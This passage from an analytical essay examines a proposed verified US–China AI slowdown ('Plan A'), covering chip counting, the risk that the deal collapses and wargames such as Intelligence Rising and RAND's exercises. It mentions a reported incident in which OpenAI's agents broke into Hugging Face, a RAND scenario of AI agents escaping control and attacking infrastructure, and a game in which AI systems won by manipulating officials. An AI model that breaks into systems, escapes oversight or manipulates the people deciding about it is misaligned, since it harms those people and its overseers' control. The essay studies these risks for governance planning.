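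If the leader is ahead by 0.35, racing gives it 0.875 and it should refuse. The runner-up gains from signing at any lead, but at this level of e the leader gains only if its lead is below 0.32. A president who thinks the lead is comfortable or the danger is small therefore has no reason to sign, however good the inspection system is.

Friedman's account of the bargaining is similar. The plan gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see a deal that kept America decisively ahead as containment. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and hardware, so it gains from AI arms control if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The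 argument is about AI arms control in general, but hawks could use it against this plan.

China might not consent either. According to Friedman, the plan's supplementary answers suggest that the Communist Party hasn't yet understood how important superintelligence is and will change its mind when it does. He replies that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI of their own to an international arrangement that opens their laboratories to foreigners and limits their army. This seems right, because the team's argument shows that China would be better off with a tie than with second place, but shows less about how much secrecy the Party would give up to get a tie.

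He also doubts that a president could get America to carry out its side of the agreement. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts would hear property claims, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would each bargain over their part in the chip industry. Alexander, however, describes the chip-making countries other than the US and China as client states on very short leashes.

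In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He believes domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He answers the objection that China would race ahead in the meantime by arguing that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. One early measure on the team's list would require companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their computing power for customers and only 20 percent for research.

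This would make the story more believable, because a president could take the first steps without a foreign partner or unusual wisdom. It also depends on how closely China follows American AI development. If Chinese companies made progress on their own, the US would lose part of its lead by slowing down before any agreement was signed.

Another critic, Richard Ngo, thinks the plan reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. He would rather tell policymakers that nobody can win such a race, since the winner would lose control of its own AI. Kokotajlo said that Ngo might be right, but that the team wanted to start from what officials in Washington already believed.

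### Counting the chips

The team assumes that each government will cheat if it can, so the agreement has to work without trust. Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design advanced AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can manufacture them. Under the plan, the two governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories.

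They then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. The team estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Owners would have to move these chips to licensed sites that the other side can inspect.

Monitors would record and publish the activity in research centres, where developers train new models. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private, but engineers would limit the speed of the connections between their chips, making it extremely inefficient to train a large model there. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

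NIPP objects that AI is unsuited to arms control that relies on counting and capping, because it is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Plan A avoids much of this problem by counting inputs instead of weapons, but it has no similar way to count talent.

For the missing 1.5 percent of chips, the team assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden them and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A rule of thumb that Kokotajlo gave Lawfare makes this plausible. He guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times faster, and a tenth as much makes it three times slower. With 1.5 percent of the chips, research would be about seven times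 slower, so work that took a year and a half with all of them would take about eleven years.

Smuggling could make the estimate wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Sales records are least useful for these chips because the recorded buyer no longer has them.

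If inspectors found every chip that China had bought legally or made itself, and nine out of ten of the smuggled ones, about 3.3 percent of China's computing power would stay hidden. The hidden project would be about five times slower than an open one, not seven, and the eleven years would become less than eight. Unless smuggling grows as fast as the industry, this probably overstates the problem for 2029, when the chips of 2025 will be a small part of the total.

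A hidden project could also read everything that the open ones publish. The team tries to limit this by letting computing power grow while holding back improvements in algorithms, because a spy can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The decade is therefore a rough estimate, though much depends on it.

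*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan unusually rigorous about things that people can count. The plan's team worked through a covert Chinese programme built under a hydroelectric dam and showed why it would probably fail. But inspections only produce evidence, and somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. Publishing the research should help, because outside scientists could examine it too, but it can't force a president to act on what they find or stop him from citing an innocent discrepancy as a reason to leave the agreement.

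Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, verification work on physical inspection, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario allows roughly three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

### What a collapse would leave behind

The team expects trouble even if the inspections work. According to Friedman, it puts the chance of the deal breaking down or suffering serious damage within a decade at about 48 percent. A collapse could be worse than no agreement, because by then there might be 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. By Kokotajlo's rule, 100 times as much computing power makes research about ten times faster, so a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about five weeks.

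Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this accumulated computing power "dry tinder", according to the Lawfare interview. The plan's fourth principle, mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to address this. Every new data centre would have a kill switch that either government could use. If either government distrusted the switches, America could instead build its new centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them.

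Kokotajlo thinks a plan without this device could still work but would be riskier. If the agreement broke down, the two countries might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and a switch is less likely than a missile to start a world war. Friedman fears instead that machines so valuable and exposed would tempt each side to strike first, even on a false alarm. He also notes that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own views.

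Even a perfect switch would restore only the computing power of 2029. Governments can't take back research once companies have published it, as a reader replied to the AI Futures Project. America also wouldn't recover its lead, because one of the plan's aims is to let others catch up.

In the race model, with e still at 0.4, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 87.5 percent, and losing the lead entirely makes disaster certain. If the leader expects the deal to fail with probability 0.48 and believes failure would leave it with no lead, signing is worth 0.52 × 0.8, or about 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from racing now.

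That is a harsh assumption, because the years before the collapse would also have produced safety research, which makes precautions easier. Signing becomes the better choice again if the leader expects even 0.18 from the race that follows a collapse. So Davidson's objection doesn't defeat the plan, but it shows that the early years have to produce safety research quickly enough that a broken agreement still leaves the world better prepared than it was in 2029.

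### A limit that rises

The plan caps how capable AI may become. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount, and existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models in the monitored centres. Everyone in the world can use these models. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at nearly all tasks, the governments almost entirely stop raising the cap. Billions of these systems then work on making a superintelligence that people can trust. Until that work succeeds, the plan relies mainly on containing the AI systems so that they can do little harm even if they are untrustworthy.

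Life would still change quickly for most people during the slowdown. By 2032–33 the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent a year, and countries later agree to cap growth at 100 percent a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The plan deals with the loss of income more convincingly than the loss of work. The team ranks job losses fourth among the five problems it wants to solve, behind loss of control, concentrated power and a world war, and ahead of terrorists with bioweapons.

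Growth at this speed also creates a new race. If America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore adds another agreement, which confines AI-driven growth to heavily monitored zones. Each addition solves a problem in the story but gives the parties something else to disagree about.

In the scenario, governments in 2040 give AI systems they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, notes that 2040 is a guess and that the team seems careful not to say a handover then would be wise. One critic in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". That critic might accept every prediction in the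 scenario and still reject it, because the dispute is over whether its ending is a success.

### Ideas that need few chips

All of this works by controlling computing power. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that someone might discover a learning method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers publish and share, much as the United States has long restricted military radar technology, and to limit the most advanced knowledge to people with security clearances.

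The team answered that the plan already tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments held such a method. Each could run it in secret, and the agreement would provide no way to detect this. The first reader conceded that this would still be very bad, and said the restrictions were meant to gain time.

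The likelihood of such a discovery is uncertain. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden breakthroughs needing far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare, and that the plan gives no special reason to expect more of them. Another reader in the launch discussion estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. These are reasonable grounds for treating the danger as small in any one year, but the plan has to last eleven years, during which chips improve and billions of expert-level AI systems do research.

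One proposed variant would reverse the plan's priorities. Governments would severely restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue more slowly, whereas the published plan would build many data centres and hold back algorithms. The variant's proposer, who had worked on the project for months, thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. If the agreement collapsed, less computing power would be available for rapid AI development. But the variant would also produce less of the wealth that the published plan uses to make the deal attractive to other countries.

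### Why the deal has a time limit

The team expects the agreement to fail eventually, so it wants the parties to finish the agreement's main work within a decade or two. Alexander's main example of such a failure is nuclear arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that it was the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces. By Alexander's count, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

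Other pressures also grow with time. The hidden 1.5 percent becomes dangerous after a decade or so. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's equipment may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors would have too many places to check. As the danger from AI falls, the dangers AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics, become a larger share of the total danger.

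The team's estimate of a 48 percent chance of collapse over ten years gives a rough idea of how much risk waiting adds. It is equivalent to about 6 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance would be 28 percent over five years, 73 percent over twenty and 80 percent over twenty-five. In reality the rate would vary. It might fall as inspectors and officials got used to working together, or rise as hidden projects became more promising.

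These figures bear on the main rival proposal, a complete halt lasting 25 years or more. Some readers prefer a halt because they think making AI trustworthy is far harder than the team supposes. One reader wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do next. Kokotajlo doubted that this would reach most of the population even within 60 years. The team still describes a halt as a serious proposal that might be better than its own. Its main argument against a halt is that no agreement to stop all AI progress can last long enough, and that China may be a stronger competitor when the race resumes.

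Plan A shares part of this weakness. According to 80,000 Hours, if nobody has worked out how to make trustworthy AI by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. The parties would then depend on an agreement its designers expect to fail, when the hidden projects were most dangerous. A halt that allowed less computing power would at least leave less of it available in those later years.

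### Plans for other levels of political will

The halt is one of four alternatives that the team sketches. It arranges all five options by speed, as choices open to an American president around 2029:

- Plan D is the default, in which the United States races as fast as it can.
- Plan C slows American companies by a few months but keeps them ahead of China.
- Plan B does the same and also slows China against its will, through strict export controls, sabotage of its computers or, at the extreme, military strikes.
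- Plan A is the verified agreement to proceed slowly.
- Plan S, for "shut it all down", is an agreement to stop.

Kokotajlo admits that the list is incomplete. A president could, for instance, slow down alone and hope that China follows.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had already used the letters A to D in 2025 for plans that need different amounts of political will. His Plan A also required a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government would work to protect its companies' lead so that they had time for safety. In Plan C, the leading company would use its own lead for safety without much help from government. In Plan D, even the company's leaders would be largely unconcerned, and a small group of worried employees would do what they could.

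Greenblatt's order is more useful to somebody who can't choose the level of political will. A researcher at an AI company may think an agreement with China is the best outcome and still work on things that would help under Plan D, because she expects that scenario. The 2040 list suits a president, who can choose among the options, but it presents doing very little as one of his choices, not as a situation he inherits.

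The comparison between the five is also uneven, since at least some of the sketches of the alternatives have no definite ending. AI 2040 expresses interest in full scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. Without them, a reader can judge whether Plan A works better than the default, but can hardly judge whether it works better than Plan C after allowing for how likely each is to be carried out.

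The list omits a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought this was the most likely result of an election fought over AI. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, that candidates would compete to sound tough, and that the US government has nationalised companies before and has broad emergency powers over industry. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands while signing treaties about it.

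Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would not want a takeover because, if all the leading companies are in one country, its government can nationalise them and leave one man in control of all the AI. He sees this as a reason to spread the companies over several countries. This explains why AI 2040 rejects nationalisation, but not why a panicking president would, which was the reader's question. A takeover in 2028 would change the rest of the story considerably, because a president who owned the laboratories could bind them to an agreement more easily and would have much less reason to publish their secrets.

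### The authors' odds

Nobody on the team thinks Plan A is likely. Friedman reports that in July 2026 the individual authors put its probability at between 3 and 15 percent. The 80,000 Hours summary of an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July gives 5 to 20 percent for a broader outcome, Plan A "or something like it".

By 3 August, when Kokotajlo spoke to Lawfare, he had raised his own figure for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. The interviewer attributed both changes to the incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo also mentioned a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Only three of the ten points that Plan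 D lost went to Plan A, and the rest must have gone to other options, so a shock that makes people want to do something doesn't necessarily make them want Plan A.

All of these estimates are older than the US–China dialogue on AI that the two governments announced in September.

Kokotajlo also thinks that about 15 percent of futures with Plan A would still end in total catastrophe. Since he gives adoption an 18 percent chance, the plan would be adopted and avoid catastrophe in about 15 percent of all futures. Halving the remaining risk would add a little over one percentage point, while raising the chance of adoption from 18 to 21 percent would add about two and a half. As with the invented treaty in the illustrative calculation, more work on adoption would probably help most.

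Kokotajlo's hope that the plan will be adopted depends on a crisis. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post, he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then.

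## Role-play exercises

In a written scenario such as *AI 2040*, one team decides what every government and company does, so it can always have the president sign a treaty. In a role-play exercise, different people make those decisions, and the people playing the president and China's leader may each reject the treaty for a reason the analyst had not thought of.

### How a game tests a proposal

The organiser assigns roles, commonly the American and Chinese governments and a leading company from each country. Each role has its own goals, and players can often keep their plans private. The organiser then describes a starting world, which can come directly from a baseline scenario such as *AI 2027*. Each turn represents a week, a year or longer. In each turn, the teams negotiate and choose their actions, and a facilitator decides what happens.

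Players introduce governance options as moves in the game. If an analyst wants to test a limit on training runs, a player has to use part of a turn to propose it and defend it against other players whose roles give them reasons to object. Players who sign an agreement to the limit may then violate it.

The players therefore supply most of the evidence on adoption and stability, but much less on effect. If the treaty holds for ten years, no player knows whether the extra time made AI safe. The facilitator or a rule written in advance determines that, so a good outcome mostly reflects what the organisers believe about safety research.

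### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn lasts two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others' and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once, rolling dice where the result is uncertain, and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everybody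 loses. If a team deploys transformative AI, the facilitator's judgement and a die roll determine whether it is safe.

These rules include a business-as-usual baseline. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. They also set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. In most games, governments did fall behind. This is little evidence about real governments, since the designers built in that tendency, but the players decide how to respond to it.

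Players usually respond by racing. When the teams publish all their research, a race between the companies almost always follows, and in most games governments back their own companies. The people playing China's government and its company tend to spend their turns at the same table, though nobody tells them to. American companies more often act without their government's knowledge. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacks the leader to keep it from finishing. The race model doesn't allow such attacks, because its runner-up can only cut its own precautions.

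Agreements tend to come late, in hurried negotiations that usually fail to satisfy both governments. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly. After the parties sign, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it is complying. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheats, though cheating is harder if the teams put effort into verification.

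Theft and elections also do damage. Teams often steal a rival's model weights or research secrets in the last turns, which can upset an arrangement that depended on who was ahead. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls a die, adjusting for events in the game, to decide whether the White House changes hands. When a Republican replaces a Democrat, the new president usually drops the old strategy and other countries stop relying on American promises. These games give some reason to doubt the assumption in *AI 2040* that its agreement survives two elections.

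Role-play exercises can cast doubt on a proposal only to the extent that players behave as real decision-makers would. Most players were young, well-educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States and steadier in its policy. That portrayal reflects a Western idea of how Beijing would behave, so it isn't evidence that Beijing would sign a treaty or keep to it.

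### Who waited, and what coordination achieved

At the end of almost every game in the study, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

The players were also more worried about AI than most people. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. If people like these won't wait, a chief executive with shareholders might be even less likely to.

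But players lose nothing when humanity dies in the game, and after several hours many will want to see how the story ends. Nobody can punish a team for what it does in the final turn. Real developers might face a similar final turn if the first transformative system settled everything, though most would expect to answer to governments and customers afterwards. The result is moderate evidence that voluntary restraint fails in the final stage, and weaker evidence about restraint five years earlier.

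Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pauses players agreed to before that point did better and often prevented catastrophe, although they call such pauses perhaps less realistic. They also report that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between actors with strong reasons to compete, but they do not say how many games ended well or how many of those involved coordination.

Even an exact count of the good endings would not show whether coordination helps unless we also knew how many games had coordination in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 43 games ended well and that players had coordinated in 9 of those 10. The table shows what this would mean for different totals.

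| Games with coordination | Ended well with coordination | Ended well without it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| 36 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 40 | 9 of 40 (23%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Coordination looks like the key to survival in the top row and slightly harmful in the bottom row. The top row is probably the best guide to treaties, since few games had a treaty to slow down or build jointly. Looser coordination, such as a joint safety organisation among American companies, was common in the middle of the game, so the lower rows may be a better guide to it. An analyst needs to know about the games in which players coordinated and lost anyway.

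Most of the study's findings are the impressions of the three facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted the games, groups and places, and estimated how many players had expert knowledge, but they relied on the facilitators for what happened in the games. The facilitators had filled in a record form for 17 of the 43 games and written reports for clients on about a quarter. Each listed his own answers to three broad questions, and a colleague who had not run any games then led a session in which they grouped the answers by theme. They acknowledge that they are relying on memory when they write "often" or "usually", and that they designed the game, ran it and wrote it up themselves. They also warn that the three facilitators learned from one another's games, so their agreement isn't three independent opinions.

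Gruetzemacher and colleagues also excluded the games that would be most informative about particular proposals. These were the games that used a "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 and based on research into ways of governing the most advanced AI. In the included games, players had to invent their own policies, and people on government teams often struggled to think of good ones. A proposal may therefore be rare in these games only because the players hadn't heard of it.

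The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states, because a government that expects to be ruled by its rival's AI will fight to prevent it. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" if such a guarantee were in place. In the race model, the guarantee lowers enmity. But it would have to bind a country that had just become the most powerful in history, and the facilitators say they don't know how to ensure that.

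### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter games on a platform called Infinite Potential. By October 2025 it had held 52 exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Each exercise lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

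The participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The exercise has two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise like today's, much as in Karnofsky's nearcasts. Participants discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, so a governance option can be one of them.

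*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-play exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

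Participants' preferred approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they favoured an assertive response to pre-empt it elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents had escaped control, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so in all four runs they asked for better ways to trace an attack.

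That request arose partly because the scenario hid the attacker. The clash between the responses is more informative because it gives analysts a specific failure to test for in an agreement on joint action against runaway AI. During the first week, Washington may think it is at war with the other signatory. The participants also listed steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A proposal made up of such steps would be easier to adopt while the attacker was still unknown.

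Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the participants shows how much the groups varied. Of the 50 places across the four runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33, and current or former senior officials of the rank in question filled seven. One session consisted entirely of current and former officials. In another, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. The demand for tracing came up in both sessions, which gives it some weight. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario.

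A different RAND scenario comes closer to the choice in *AI 2040*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already achieved it and asks Washington for support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put more weight on the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants divided according to their beliefs about risk, although they were all advising the same president on the same crisis. This suggests that, for supporters of a treaty, who sits on the committee advising the president may matter as much as what the treaty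 says.

However, no participant in these exercises plays China. The scenario's writers decide what China does, so the exercises can show whether American officials would recommend an agreement, but not whether China would accept it or cheat on it.

Later exercises have covered a wider range of crises and players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and armed groups race to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and gave the highest priority to early warning of outbreaks. This is a reason to compare any proposed restriction on models with putting the same effort into disease surveillance.

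In another series, the players are business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), which invites the public to vote on statements about it. Including these players makes sense for any option that companies would have to carry out, because officials playing alone could agree to shut down every delivery robot in the country without hearing from any of the owners.

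### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The tabletop exercise that contributed to *AI 2027* gives more participants goals to pursue. Players represent governments, companies and people who work on AI safety, and one person plays the AI systems, whose goals may not match what their developers intended. A session can take six hours or more.

Other groups can easily adapt the format. Sentient Futures, an animal welfare organisation, ran the exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it around the future of farming. In its *AGI Animals Wargame*, participants took roles matched to their expertise and negotiated in character for four rounds over three hours. The organisers described the starting scenario as an amateur forecast.

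The AI Futures Project tells scenario writers to keep asking whether the world is in equilibrium, and a game can make that easier. A writer working alone has to look for China's best reply, then OpenBrain's, then the White House's, and will probably tire of it. In a game, each actor has a player whose only job is to find a better move. If everyone plays their role well, the story should contain few events that depend on an actor overlooking its own interests.

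The story a role-play produces may not be an equilibrium, because players have only minutes to decide and some will miss their best move. The organiser can check afterwards by telling each player what the others did and asking whether they would have acted differently. If the person playing China would have left the treaty in the second turn, the group can replay from that turn. An agreement that survives several rounds of this is at least stable against any move the players thought of.

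One participant has described playing two versions of the AI Futures exercise. In one, an unusually worried and competent American president led an international pause, much as in *AI 2040*, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was unusually worried and competent, everyone else behaved as the organisers expected, and the AI systems won easily.

China had little to offer. It was behind in computing power, and the leading American company and the White House saw no need for a deal. Even friendly countries such as Brazil would not back China's proposal for fear of offending Washington. In the first version of the exercise, China had readily accepted a deal because its alternative was to lose the race. The players' bargaining produced the same asymmetry that the race model implies. For a treaty's supporters, this suggests that persuading Beijing first would achieve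 little.

Two games are only weak evidence, though. Kokotajlo, who helped design the exercise, thought China could have played more aggressively. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. The player who controls the AI systems also draws the systems' goals at random from a set that includes benign and hostile ones, so a different draw could have changed either ending.

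The facilitator's rulings also matter. In the second version, the AI systems won largely by persuasion, advising all the important people and exploiting their quarrels, and the participant was not sure that real systems would be so persuasive. Another player wanted more realistic rulings on creative strategies, but found that the facilitator only had time for quick guesses.

### Language models as players

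Language models could in principle play some of these roles, which would make games much cheaper to repeat. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tried one as the adversary in a wargame about an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes how defence attachés from NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf AI system, which the organisers had given a small amount of extra prompting, some structured preparation and measures of the adversary's national priorities. The organisers wanted to know whether the system could credibly imitate a state across several domains, and were not assessing the attachés.

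Testing a treaty requires more than a model that plays a crisis game credibly. An attaché may find a model convincing as an opponent because it makes sensible moves and explains them well, but this does not show whether a real government would sign a treaty in 12 percent or 40 percent of such situations. To learn how a model's choices differ from people's, an organiser would have to give both the same role from the same starting point many times and compare how often they sign, cheat and attack.

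Without a comparison to human players, a large number of games can mislead. If a model is 20 percentage points more willing to sign an agreement than a human player, 500 games with that model will give a precise estimate that is 20 points too high. Every game has the same bias, so adding more games doesn't reduce it.

Models may be more useful for finding loopholes. An analyst could have one play a government that wants to evade a limit on training runs, and collect every trick it comes up with over hundreds of games. An engineer or a lawyer can then check whether each trick would work. The model doesn't need to resemble a Chinese official, because a loophole is a problem no matter who finds it.

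### Playing the same start with and without the treaty

None of these exercises compares otherwise identical games with and without a particular governance option available. The two versions of the AI Futures exercise come closest, but they differed in who was wise, not in which options were available. *Bad Blood*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CNAS on a wargame in which the players got through only six days of fighting, sensibly describes such exercises as indicative and says that more exercises and other kinds of analysis should always test their results.

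A proper comparison would give every group of players the same starting world, roles and written list of shocks, such as an accident in the third turn. The organiser would then randomly assign each group to one of three versions of the exercise.

| Version | What the players find at the start | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No treaty | What happens otherwise |
| Treaty on offer | A drafted text that any team may propose | Adoption, and the overall value of having the text ready |
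| Treaty in force | A treaty that every party has signed | Stability and effect |

The tempting way to read the second version is to compare the groups that signed with those that did not. That would be a mistake. Suppose that 8 groups out of 20 are cautious by temperament and 12 are reckless, and that with no treaty the cautious ones have 2 disasters and the reckless ones 10. Now offer everyone a treaty that does nothing at all. The cautious groups sign it and still have 2 disasters in 8 games (25 percent), while the reckless ones refuse it and have 10 in 12 (83 percent). The treaty looks wonderful, yet there are 12 disasters in 20 games with or without it. The organiser has to compare all the groups that had the treaty on offer with all the groups in the baseline. (The same trap may lie behind the link between coordination and good outcomes in Intelligence Rising.)

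The organiser also has to decide what to do if players in the baseline invent the treaty themselves. Forbidding it means comparing the treaty with a world that has none, while allowing it shows what a prepared text adds to whatever people would have come up with anyway. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend having treaty texts ready before a crisis, and the second comparison would test that advice fairly directly.

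Such a comparison needs many games. If disaster occurs in 60 percent of baseline games and the treaty cuts this to 40 percent, an organiser needs about 97 games of each version, or 194 in total, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Playing that many would have taken Intelligence Rising almost 18 years at its pace of about 11 games a year, and would take RAND nearly four years at the pace of its first 52 exercises. Detecting a cut from 80 to 40 percent would take only about 23 games of each version, so organisers could detect only very large effects with the number of games they have run so far.

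Researchers can test a proposal with many fewer games if they record the final probability of a safe outcome instead of the result of the last die roll. When a game of Intelligence Rising ends with a 70 percent chance that the new system is safe, the roll reduces this to success or failure and discards information. If the recorded probabilities typically varied by about 20 points from game to game, 16 games with the proposal and 16 without would be enough to detect a 20-point improvement. Players could still roll for drama after the facilitator records the probability.

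The exercise also needs to control for differences between facilitators. Those who ran Intelligence Rising differed over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how safe to make an advanced system. If one generous facilitator ran most of the treaty games, that could produce the whole apparent effect of the treaty. These differences largely cancel out if each facilitator runs every version equally often. The facilitator will know which version is being played, but outside judges could score the state of the world from a summary that does not mention the treaty.

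Random assignment does not correct for who volunteers. Officials who agree to play a game about AI probably take the subject more seriously than colleagues who decline, so a treaty may do better among them than in a real cabinet. For a US–China treaty, the most valuable change would be to have people who have worked in the Chinese government play China. Some might refuse to say publicly what Beijing would do, so the organiser would have to promise them anonymity.

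## Testing one proposal across several futures

Every version of a game like this still starts from one world. If that world has two leading countries and fast progress, even 200 well-run games give little evidence of how the treaty would do if ten countries led or if progress stalled. The same problem arose with the law requiring a person to approve major AI decisions. It imposed little burden and was worth having if organisations adopted AI slowly, but it did nothing about the main danger in Take-Off. An analyst who had tested it against only one of those baselines would have had no reason to doubt the result.

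She can instead draw up a table with a row for each proposal and a column for each future, perhaps the five British scenarios or CFG's, and score every proposal in every column. The scores can come from written scenarios, games or models. Choosing between the proposals afterwards is harder, because few score best in every column.

### Regret

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, sets out a method called robust decision making for choices made under deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or which outcomes are better. Advanced AI meets all three conditions, because people disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether handing decisions to trustworthy machines would be a success.

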